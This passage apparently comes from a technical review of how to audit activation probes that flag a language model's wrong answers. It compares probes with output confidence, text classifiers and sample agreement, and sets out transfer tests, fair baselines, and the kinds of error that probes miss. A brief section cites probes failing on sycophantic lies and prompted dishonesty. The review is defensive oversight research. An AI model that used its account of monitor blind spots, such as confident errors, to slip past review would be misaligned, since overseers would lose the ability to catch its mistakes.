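The hidden-state probe trained on biographies lost between 0.10 and 0.16 when the subject changed, and it was even weaker when trained on the benchmarks. Srey and colleagues present the internal variance probe as a reasonable starting point for a developer with no labelled long answers. But the entropy of the output probabilities, which is one of that probe's three inputs, did as well or slightly better without any training, so the other two inputs seem to have added nothing on long text.

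More labels mostly helped on the subject they came from. For Qwen, increasing the number of labeled biography claims from 64 to 256 raised the hidden-state probe's AUROC by 0.133 on biographies and by 0.038 on the other groups. A developer who tracked only the biography score would greatly overestimate how much the probe was improving on the other groups.

Differences in labelling may explain part of the fall. The labelling model received reference evidence for the training biographies but not for the other eight groups. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims as true in the training biographies and 67% in the other set of biographies, although the prompts were almost identical. The two sets cover different people, but a labelling model without evidence is also likely to accept more false claims. The researchers had already replaced one labelling model that had marked every claim in a sample about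 books as true. A fair test of transfer would use the same labelling method for all the groups.

### How many kinds of data a probe needs

If probes fail on unfamiliar tasks, a developer could collect more examples or more kinds of examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared these options for probes trained on conversations written by language models. The probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. None estimated uncertainty, so the results apply to uncertainty probes only by analogy.

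Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations and estimated how many it took to reach half of the eventual gain in AUROC. On Gemma-3-27B, the median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. When the training conversations were all of the same kind as the test conversations, half the gain took only 7 to 11 examples for any of the three targets, so the higher median may not mean that following instructions is inherently harder to detect.

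How well a probe worked on new kinds of conversation depended on what it was trained to detect. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. On real conversations, the AUROCs were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59, respectively. Probes for following instructions largely needed training examples from each kind of conversation.

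Checkervarty turned this into a rule of thumb. If a target covers K kinds of data and the average transfer AUROC is T, a mixed training set needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind does. With perfect transfer (T = 1), R is 1. With none (T = 0.5), R equals K, so every kind needs a full set of its own. For the six kinds of real instruction data, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. On 12 of 14 real test sets, the formula came within a factor of two.

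Hidden-state probes for correctness had an AUROC of about 0.60 across task types in Srey and colleagues' experiments, which makes them look more like the instruction probes than the high-stakes ones. If the analogy holds, a developer who can label 2,000 examples should take a few hundred from each kind of question the assistant receives instead of all 2,000 from trivia.

### No general signal, or training data too narrow to find it?

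Poor transfer has two competing explanations. The model may have different signals for errors in different skills, with no signal that covers them all. Or it may have a general signal that a probe misses because, within any one dataset, other features distinguish right from wrong answers more easily.

Two other papers also found evidence of separate signals, as Orgad and colleagues did. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared linear probes trained on different tasks and found that their directions were nearly at right angles to each other. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found a similar divide in probes that detect unanswerable questions. Their average AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.77 to 0.97 when they were trained on one of two sets of maths problems and tested on the other. But probes trained on questions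 about things nobody knows scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets. Questions that are unanswerable for different reasons apparently leave different traces in the hidden states.

Right angles between probes trained on different datasets are weaker evidence against a shared direction than they seem. Suppose that in every dataset, wrong answers differ from right ones by one unit along a shared direction c and by three units along a direction specific to that dataset, with all of these directions at right angles. If the specific directions are a in one dataset and b in another, probes based on the difference between class averages point along c + 3a and c + 3b. Their cosine similarity is only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, even though both contain c. If a developer pools N such datasets of equal size, the dataset-specific parts shrink relative to c, and the cosine similarity between the pooled direction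 and c is 1/√(1 + 9/N). This is 0.32 for one dataset and 0.90 for 40.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on diverse datasets (more than 40, according to Poulis and colleagues) and tested them on types of task left out of training. A probe based on the difference between class averages beat two baselines on seven of eight test datasets. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that failed even though the information was still present. The truth and the answer prescribed to the model were perfectly correlated in the training data, so the probe couldn't learn which one to track, and ordinary validation didn't reveal the problem. Training on more examples, drawn from mixed contexts, recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 on that task.

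Bhandari and colleagues say their results show that a transferable signal exists. Their probes beat chance on both new datasets, but those datasets also asked short factual questions, so the experiment didn't test transfer to a new type of task. A developer could also easily lose the part of the signal that transfers by compressing the hidden states. When the researchers reduced Gemma's hidden states from 2,304 numbers to the 64 directions with the most variation, the probe kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on trivia but only 56% on questions about obscure people and things.

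*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports a position between the two explanations. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on lies told to please the user. They also did poorly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, which made true statements less expected than false ones.

The most likely explanation seems to be that different tasks partly share an uncertainty signal, and that diverse training data helps probes generalize up to a point. Seven datasets can be too few. When Srey and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on all seven of theirs, the AUROCs on long text were only 0.55 to 0.59. To separate the explanations, researchers could hold the total number of labels fixed, spread them over increasing numbers of task types, and test on a type left out each time. If the AUROC kept rising well above that of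 output confidence, narrow training data would be the main problem, but if it levelled off near output confidence, there would be little general signal left to find.

### A minimum transfer test

An auditor can find out whether a particular probe transfers without settling that dispute. The following test requires only labelled answers from the model and access to its hidden states.

1. Freeze the probe, including its layer, token position and calibration, before looking at any test data. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, four of six models failed the transfer test when the researchers chose one layer for all datasets. All six failed when they chose the layer from the training dataset alone.
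2. List the kinds of question the assistant receives. Collect answers to at least one new dataset of a familiar kind, one new type of task and a sample of real requests in the assistant's usual format. About 100 right and 100 wrong answers of each kind give an AUROC near 0.70 a standard error of about 0.04. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, finding 100 errors means labelling about 1,000 answers.
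3. Label every kind in the same way, and have a person check a sample from each.
4. Include cases that separate uncertainty from its likely stand-ins, such as short wrong answers, long right ones and negated statements.
5. Report the AUROC for each kind separately, without reversing any that fall below 0.5, and put output confidence beside it.
6. If the training data can be divided into kinds, also train a probe on each kind and test it on the others. The weakest pairs show where the developer needs more labels.

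The auditor should set the pass mark before running the test. *Knowing When Not to Answer* fails a probe if its average AUROC on other datasets is 0.65 or lower, or if it falls by 0.20 or more. By this standard, Srey and colleagues' last-token probe on Qwen passes on new datasets of the same task type and fails on new task types. The pass mark is low for a probe used as an alarm: under the bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.66 would catch about a quarter of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. If the probe fails on one kind of question, the developer can add a few hundred labelled answers of that kind to the training set and test the new probe on answers left out of training. Until it passes, the overseer should use some other method to choose which of those answers to review.

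## Measuring what the probe adds to the model's visible output

Even a probe that transfers to new questions may be redundant. Without access to hidden states, an overseer can estimate the risk of an error from the model's token probabilities, from agreement between several sampled answers, or from the text itself. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the probe adds when the overseer already uses these signals well. The text-only classifier, used earlier to check for surface cues, also serves as a baseline for this comparison.

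### Why hidden states can't contain more than the text

A model computes its hidden states from the text it has read and written so far, using fixed weights. If O is that text and A is the hidden states, then A = f(O). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes the consequence as

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where Y is the outcome the probe predicts, such as whether the answer is wrong. The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the hidden states would reduce the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the text. It is zero because the text fixes the hidden states. Any rule h(A) that a probe applies is also a rule on the text, h(f(O)), so the best possible text classifier is at least as good as the best possible probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* made this argument earlier for probes of grammar.

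The argument applies only if the overseer sees everything the model saw. If a system prompt or part of the reasoning is hidden from the overseer, the activations may carry information about it. Token probabilities contain less information than the text, because the model computes them from its hidden states and discards much of what those states contain. A probe can therefore have information that the token probabilities lack.

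The ceiling also assumes an observer with unlimited data and computing power. The digits of 3,599 determine whether the number is prime, but a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled numbers is unlikely to learn that it equals 59 × 61. If a model had found the factors and its hidden states clearly marked the number as composite, a linear probe might need only a few hundred examples to detect this. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows that processing a text can make it more informative to an observer who learns from limited data. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what the hidden states add by comparing a classifier given a baseline with one given the baseline plus the hidden states.

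A probe's only possible advantage over the text is therefore that it needs less data or computation. Gao points out that showing this requires either a learning curve, which plots the score against the number of labels, or a comparison that gives both methods the same resources.

The size of a gain also depends on how much there was to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

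share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task whose floor and ceiling are known exactly. When the type of data changed, the probe's R², the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the lower R² reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation. Nobody knows the ceiling for a language model's errors on open questions, so comparing raw gains across datasets is risky.

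Garg also re-examined four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and their users' demographics. Some claims held up against a baseline computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

### How much of the signal is output confidence

Carmichael measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for output confidence. For each token of Wikipedia text, the loss was −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A linear probe learned to predict from a hidden state whether this loss was higher than expected from two controls: the probability of the model's top token and the length of the hidden-state vector.

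The measure is a partial rank correlation. It replaces every quantity by its rank, uses a linear regression to predict the ranks of the probe score and of the loss from those of the controls, and correlates what the regressions leave unexplained:

ρ_partial = corr(s − ŝ, ℓ − ℓ̂).

Here s and ℓ are the ranks of the probe score and the loss, and ŝ and ℓ̂ are their predicted values. With a single control c, this equals

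ρ_partial = (ρ_sℓ − ρ_sc ρ_ℓc) / √((1 − ρ_sc²)(1 − ρ_ℓc²)).

Suppose the probe score and the loss have a correlation of 0.50, and each has a correlation of 0.60 with the model's lack of confidence. Controlling for confidence leaves a partial correlation of (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22, which is less than half of the original correlation.

Carmichael also tried stricter controls. One was the entropy of the token probabilities, which reflects the whole distribution instead of only its peak. Another was a small neural network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden state, from which the model computes its token probabilities. The table shows the correlations that remained for two models.

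| Controls | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 |
| Top probability and vector length | 0.289 | 0.240 |
| The same, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 |
| The same two, plus the final-layer network | 0.140 | 0.137 |

Across 14 models, the two standard controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. Noise doesn't explain the remainder, since a probe trained on shuffled labels for GPT-2 scored only 0.014. Poor calibration doesn't explain it either, because 0.319 remained when a neural network combined the two controls non-linearly.

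Carmichael calls the part that remains after controlling for the final-layer network "output-independent", which seems too strong given the Qwen figures. Controlling for entropy left 0.103, less than the 0.137 left after controlling for the network, even though the last layer's hidden state determines the entropy. The network evidently failed to capture some of the information in the output, and controlling for both would probably leave less.

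### Models in which the signal fades

The remaining correlation differed greatly between models. Carmichael followed two of them, Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B, through training. Both belong to a family of research models trained on the same data with nearly the same procedure. The table shows the partial correlation after the two standard controls. Carmichael treats values of 0.15 or less as too weak to count, because random and poorly trained probes also produce them.

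| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models had the signal early in training and lost it around step 16,000, but only the 1B model had regained it by the end of training. At that point, with the final-layer network as an extra control, the remaining signal was 0.120 for the 1B model and 0.003 for the 1.4B model. The 1.4B model predicted text better, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be easier to monitor.

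Carmichael attributes the difference to architecture. Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and so does Pythia 410M, which scored 0.105. The six other sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. A second 1.4B model, trained on the data with duplicates removed, scored 0.100, so the low value is at least repeatable. But none of the six other sizes has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the experiment can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Carmichael reports a permutation test with p = 0.036, the smallest value possible with eight models. Picking the two lowest scorers would always produce that value, so the test means little unless Carmichael chose the grouping before seeing the scores.

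The score also drops in Llama, from 0.286 for the 1B model to 0.091 for the 3B model and 0.093 for the 8B model. These models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size causes the drop. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers, number of heads and vector length as Llama 8B, but scored 0.313. An auditor therefore has to measure the signal in the model being audited.

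A probe for wrong answers may still work on a model that scores low on this measure. When Li and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of two of these models on multiple-choice questions, hidden states added about twice as much to other signals for Llama 8B as for Qwen 7B, even though Carmichael's score was lower for Llama (0.093) than for Qwen (0.255).

Loss on the next token is evidently a poor guide to whether a probe can detect wrong answers, because a token can have a high loss when the text could reasonably have continued in several ways. Most of Carmichael's results concern this loss rather than correctness, and they come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, several of which are years old.

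### One error in eight

Carmichael also tested whether the probes catch wrong answers that output confidence misses. Probes trained on Wikipedia text scored three instruction-tuned models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, medical exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. One alarm flagged the 20% of answers that the probe rated most suspect, and another flagged the 20% with the lowest output confidence. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors set off only the probe's alarm. In the other two, the figures were 6.6% and 4.1%.

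The result, about one in eight, is a share of all errors, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the confident errors that confidence monitoring misses. Random flags would also catch some of the errors that confidence monitoring misses. If confidence monitoring catches a share r of all errors, flagging 20% of answers at random catches another 0.2 × (1 − r) on average. For GPT-2's token predictions, Carmichael puts this random figure at 13.0%, compared with 14.9% for the probe.

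Carmichael didn't calculate how much random flags would have added on the question sets, but we can bound it for one of them. Qwen got 40% of the medical questions wrong, so an alarm that flags 20% of answers can catch at most half of the errors. If the confidence alarm did no worse than chance, it caught between 20% and 50% of the errors, and random flags would have added between 10% and 16%. The probe added 13.4%, so this result doesn't show that it did better than chance.

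Reviewing every answer flagged by either the probe or the model's confidence could also mean reviewing up to 40% of the answers. An overseer with that much time could instead flag more answers by confidence alone, which was more precise than the probe at every flag rate tested. For confidently wrong answers about common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.499 to 0.568.

### Adding the probe to everything else

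Li and colleagues tested wrong answers directly and used a much stronger baseline. They trained a separate classifier on each of five kinds of information: which answer the model chose, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, the prompt, and generation signals, including token probabilities and agreement between samples. Another classifier combined the five scores. They then added the probe's score as a sixth input and measured the change in AUROC. The first task in the table is the cybersecurity task described earlier, in which wrong answers contain invented identifiers.

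| Task and model | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

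The probe's own AUROC was highest on the task where it improved least on the baseline. On that task, a baseline classifier that saw only the identifiers in Qwen's answers already had an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. A better way of reading the hidden states raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but adding the probe to the baseline still improved the AUROC by only 0.004.

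A weak baseline makes the probe look more useful. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the baseline in the table used only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues included the full response in the baseline, the probe's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052). Removing the generation signals from the baseline increased the probe's gain but made the combined system worse.

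We can convert these gains into errors caught per day for the assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day, 1,000 of them wrong. We assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier transfer example, and that the alarm flags 10% of correct answers. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline would then catch about 505 errors a day, and adding the probe would raise that to about 570. On the identifier task, adding the probe would catch four or five more errors a day.

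Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, made a similar comparison for a different target. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They used a computer algebra system to check that the detail couldn't change the answer. They called a set "sensitive" if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which divides its probability by about 1.65 or more. They then tested whether a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states could predict, before the model answered, which of 135 sets were sensitive.

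The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and 0.480 for a language model asked to judge the problems. A classifier given only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and trained on the same labels, came closer at 0.727. The difference of 0.033 between this classifier and the probe has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the experiment can't show which is better. If the difference stayed the same, it would take roughly 1,400 sets for the interval to exclude zero. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because Mishra and colleagues report its score at the best of 28 layers.

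Other measures gave mixed results. The probe had a slightly better Brier score than entropy (0.204 compared with 0.214), but entropy had the lower calibration error. At a 10% false-alarm rate, entropy missed 64.3% of the sensitive sets. According to the paper's appendix, a model that combined hidden states with nine other measurements missed 71.4%.

That combination raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. However, entropy, one of the nine measurements in the baseline, scored 0.727 by itself. The baseline scored lower than entropy alone, probably because 135 sets are too few to fit nine inputs well. Li and colleagues guarded against this by requiring their combined baseline to score within 0.02 of its best component. This baseline scored 0.022 below entropy, so it would narrowly fail that requirement. The gain over entropy alone would be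 0.045.

A set can be sensitive even if the model answers all four versions correctly, so this experiment provides little evidence about detecting errors. It does show how much a probe's apparent value depends on the baseline.

### Text readers and agreement between samples

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares probes with text classifiers and with agreement between samples. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Most of the tests use synthetic logic questions, which ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules.

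In the first test, the probe read the model's reasoning up to the line with the final answer. The baseline used surface features: the length of the text, the average and lowest token log-probabilities, and whether the answer had hit the length limit. When the system accepted only the 70% of answers it rated most reliable, 92.6% of the accepted answers were correct with the probe and 88.4% without it. Of the 614 answers in the test, the system accepted about 32 wrong ones with the probe and 50 without it. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the probe raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (interval 1.4 to 4.6).

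Part of this gain may come from checking an answer the model has already written. In a later audit of answers to 510 of the questions, 56% contained the correct conclusion before the final-answer line.

A second probe therefore read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a new set of harder questions, the baseline also included facts about each question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needs. This baseline scored 0.681, the probe 0.683 and the two together 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone has an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so much of the probe's original lead may have come from recognising hard questions. However, the baseline's facts included which option was correct, which gave it an unfair advantage.

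These experiments also illustrate the information ceiling. Three text classifiers read the same 48 tokens as the probe in the first set of questions. One based on word counts scored 0.641, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.552, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, scored 0.770. The text contained at least as much information as the probe extracted, but only DeBERTa extracted that much from it. DeBERTa's result also depended heavily on how the answers were labeled. When the labels were based on the first answer the model stated instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777.

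The baseline that included agreement between samples was the hardest to improve on. The model answered each question four times, and this baseline used the number of other answers that agreed with the one being scored, along with that answer's length and confidence and the facts about the question. Adding the 48-token probe changed the average error rate across coverage levels by too little to matter, −0.0004 on the logic questions (−0.0014 to 0.0005) and +0.0004 on school maths problems (−0.0003 to 0.0010).

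The probe detects some errors that agreement misses. Among logic answers that all the other readable samples agreed with, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so there were few errors left to detect. The result might be different for the trivia questions discussed earlier, where models often repeat the same error in every sample.

The gain in accuracy at 70% coverage and the null result against agreement come from different probes. The paper doesn't test whether the probe that reads nearly the whole answer adds anything to agreement. The comparison also ignores the 48-token probe's ability to stop a bad attempt early, whereas agreement can be measured only after the model has finished all four answers.

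### The baselines a probe has to beat

An auditor can assemble a fair set of competitors from these experiments.

| Baseline | What it requires | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Question features, such as length, type and difficulty | The prompt | Before the answer |
| Output confidence, including entropy | Token probabilities | As the model writes |
| A text classifier, including a fine-tuned language model | The text so far | At any point |
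| Stated confidence | Usually one more request to the model | After the answer |
| Agreement between samples, or semantic entropy | Several more answers | After all the samples |
| All of the above, combined | All of the above | After all the samples |

The baseline needs to include the question features even when the probe reads a finished answer. Subhnil and colleagues note that problem difficulty, the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer all help predict whether a reasoning model's final answer is correct.

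Each baseline should be trained on the same labels as the probe, with the same split by question. Comparing a trained probe with raw token entropy gives the probe an advantage unrelated to hidden states. Gao adds that the baseline should use only what is visible when the probe is read. If the probe is read at the prompt, the baseline should use the prompt's text and the first token's probabilities. If it is read after a finished answer, the baseline should use everything the overseer could have collected by then.

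In early versions of the looped-model experiments, the researcher combined the signals by compressing 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of surface features. The surface features kept only about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was effectively a hidden-state probe. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the other features fixed this. The auditor should also check that the combined baseline does about as well as its best component.

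A probe should be compared with output confidence on the specific error the overseer wants to find. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, probes detected a wrong intermediate result planted in a chain of arithmetic with an AUROC above 0.98, while the reported measures of output confidence stayed below 0.70. But the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, so their large lead over output confidence would have been of almost no use to an overseer looking for wrong final answers.

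The audit report should give the scores of the baseline, the probe and the two combined. It should also give the gain from adding the probe to the baseline, with an interval computed by resampling whole questions, and how many more errors the overseer would catch within the review budget. If the interval for the gain includes zero, the auditor has not shown that reading activations is worthwhile. The probe may still be worth using if it matches a baseline that needs more compute, such as agreement between samples.

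## Finding the errors the probe misses

A model hesitates over some of its errors and makes others with complete assurance. The confident errors should worry an overseer most, because nothing in the output warns a reader about them. A probe can miss most of them and still have a good average score, because its AUROC is a weighted average over types of error:

AUROC = Σ sₖ Aₖ.

Here sₖ is the share of errors that belong to type k, and Aₖ is the chance that the probe gives a random error of that type a higher error score than a random correct answer. Suppose 80% of an assistant's errors are hesitant, with an Aₖ of 0.92, and 20% are confident, with an Aₖ of 0.55. The overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.55, or about 0.85, even though the probe is only slightly better than chance at distinguishing confident errors from correct answers.

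The average also shifts when the mix of errors changes. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between samples, but about as many that they repeat every time. If a new version of the assistant made half as many hesitant errors and the same number of confident ones, the AUROC would fall to about 0.80 even if the probe detected each type as well as before.

### Breaking results down by type

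An auditor can sort the errors in the test set into types by a property measured without the probe, then calculate the AUROC and the share of errors caught for each type. The right answers and the threshold should stay the same for every type. Each type also needs enough examples. If the probe catches about half of the errors of one type, a sample of 100 of those errors gives an estimate of that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

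The most direct way to sort errors is by confidence. *Confidently Wrong* tested three models on questions about company filings and counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On the larger of two datasets, confident answers made up about 62% of the errors for Qwen3-8B, 44% for Gemma-2-9B and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe separated confident errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while no single output signal exceeded 0.63. In a pilot on all answers, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights scored 0.625, so the linear probe's lowest scores are not much better than surface features of the text allow. The scores for confident answers also leave out hesitant right answers, which tend to look suspect. Including them, as Aₖ does, would probably lower the scores for confident errors.

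Errors also differ in their causes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two models complete factual statements, such as statements about where a person was born. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago uses a real association between the name and the city. If it has learned nothing about a person, it can only produce a plausible city. To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They counted a wrong answer as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers.

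The table gives AUROCs for separating each type of error from right answers.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | LLaMA-3-8B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects and 1% on the least popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. A developer who tests a probe mainly on obscure subjects will therefore overestimate how well it works on the subjects people ask about most.

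Part of the contrast between the two types follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as unassociated if the name had less influence than in an average right answer, which already makes these errors easier to separate from right answers. They also trained a separate probe for each type, but an overseer doesn't know the type in advance and needs one probe for both. Training on a mixture lowered the score on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

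*When the Wrong Key Wins* divides errors into four groups by cause: missing knowledge, false knowledge, a distracting association in the question, and unstable inference. Uncertainty measures suit errors from unstable inference, while errors from false knowledge call for outside evidence. For errors from distraction, the paper's method removes the most influential keyword from the question and has the model answer again.

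### How a calibrated probe can miss most errors of one kind

A well-calibrated probe can still miss most errors of one kind. The numbers in this table are invented and describe 1,000 answers from a model whose probe gives only two scores.

| Predicted chance of being right | Answers | Right | Hesitant errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 720 | 10 | 70 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 120 | 20 |

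The probe is perfectly calibrated, because 720 of the 800 answers it gave a 90% chance of being correct were correct, as were 60 of the 200 it gave a 30% chance. If the overseer flags every answer with a predicted chance below 50%, the overseer catches 120 of the 130 hesitant errors but misses 70 of the 90 confident ones.

Calibration depends only on the total number of errors in each row. If the top row had 70 hesitant errors and 10 confident ones, the calibration would be the same. A developer therefore can't correct the imbalance by recalibrating the probe on all answers together.

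### Which reasoning failures a probe catches

Subhnil and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a well-calibrated probe for reasoning models. They had Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters attempt 35,854 hard maths problems, nearly always four times each. Each model produced 144,000 reasoning traces, of which the 4B model got 28,699 wrong and the 8B model got 24,871 wrong.

They sorted the wrong traces by rollout success rates, the share of continuations from a given point that end correctly. From these, they calculated the best reachable value at each step t:

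V*ₜ = the highest success rate at step t or any later tested step.

A trace is lost at the first step where V* is 0.1 or lower. Suppose the success rates at six successive points are 6/8, 4/8, 0/8, 2/8, 0/8 and 0/8. The trace is lost at the fifth point, not the third, because the model could still succeed from the fourth.

This gives three types of failure. The last two columns show how often the probe missed each type, meaning it gave a wrong trace at least a 50% chance of being right.

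| Type of failure | Best reachable value | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the model | 0.1 or lower from the start | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Trace lost at one step | Falls to 0.1 or lower partway through | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | Above 0.1 to the end | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The label "beyond the model" may include problems that the model can solve only with long reasoning. Each rollout could use at most 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could use about 16,000.

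The probe was a small transformer rather than a linear classifier. It read hidden states from two layers at each step of the trace and predicted whether the final answer would be right. Its calibration error was only 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model, and its AUROC was 0.81 for both.

A classifier that used only eleven features of the text had an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The features included how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and where the final answer appeared. The probe's lead over this classifier was about 0.04, and Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a lead of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states. But adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe wasn't entirely redundant.

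Across all three error types, the probe missed about 70% of the 4B model's wrong traces and 78% of the 8B model's. More than 80% of all traces were right, so a calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.81 rarely gives a trace less than a 50% chance of being right. An overseer could catch more errors of every type by raising the cut-off, but this would also cause more false alarms.

The probe did best on near misses, the rarest type of error. In a near miss, the model can still reach the right answer from the end of its reasoning, so the outcome is still uncertain, whereas in a lost trace it has almost no chance. These types correspond only roughly to hesitant and confident errors, because rollouts show only whether each answer is right. Eight different wrong answers look the same as one wrong answer repeated eight times.

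Other differences between traces explain much of the gap between lost traces and near misses. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at the start. The gap then shrank from 35 percentage points to 12.5 for the 8B model, and from 22 to 3.7 for the 4B model. They had set 8 points as the smallest difference that counted, so the result holds only for the larger model. They didn't measure how often the text classifier missed each type, so the classifier may have the same weakness.

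### A second probe that reverses the order

Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same two layers, labeling correct traces by their final result and wrong traces by their rollout success rates. The table shows the probability that each probe scores a random lost trace as safer than a random near miss. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Probe | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on final results | 0.67 | 0.76 |
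| Trained partly on rollout success rates | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The second probe rated lost traces as riskier than near misses, probably because of its labels. A near miss has a higher success rate at the end than a lost trace, so training pushes the probe to rate it as safer. But the two probes also differed in which steps they could read, how they weighted the steps and how long they were trained.

The reversal shows that developers can change which failures a probe misses by training it differently, since the hidden states alone don't determine this. Here, the change lowered the overall AUROC by about 0.025. Which training is better depends on what the overseer does after an alarm. Another attempt from the same point may fix a near miss, but a trace that has gone badly wrong needs a restart from an earlier step, and a problem the model can't solve needs a stronger model or a person.

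To help with that choice, Subhnil and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from solvable ones where its reasoning went wrong. The classifier used transcoder activations, a much wider encoding of the model's internal signals. It scored 0.721 for the 8B model and 0.667 for the 4B model, compared with 0.666 and 0.618 for the best methods without internal signals. With ordinary hidden states, it scored only 0.646 and 0.580, worse than those methods. The classifier works only on traces already known to be wrong.

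### Locating the faulty step

If a probe could identify the step where a trace was lost, the overseer could send the model back to just before that step. To test this, Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a simple length rule, which always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. This rule is hard to beat because traces tend to be lost late, at a median of 70% through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

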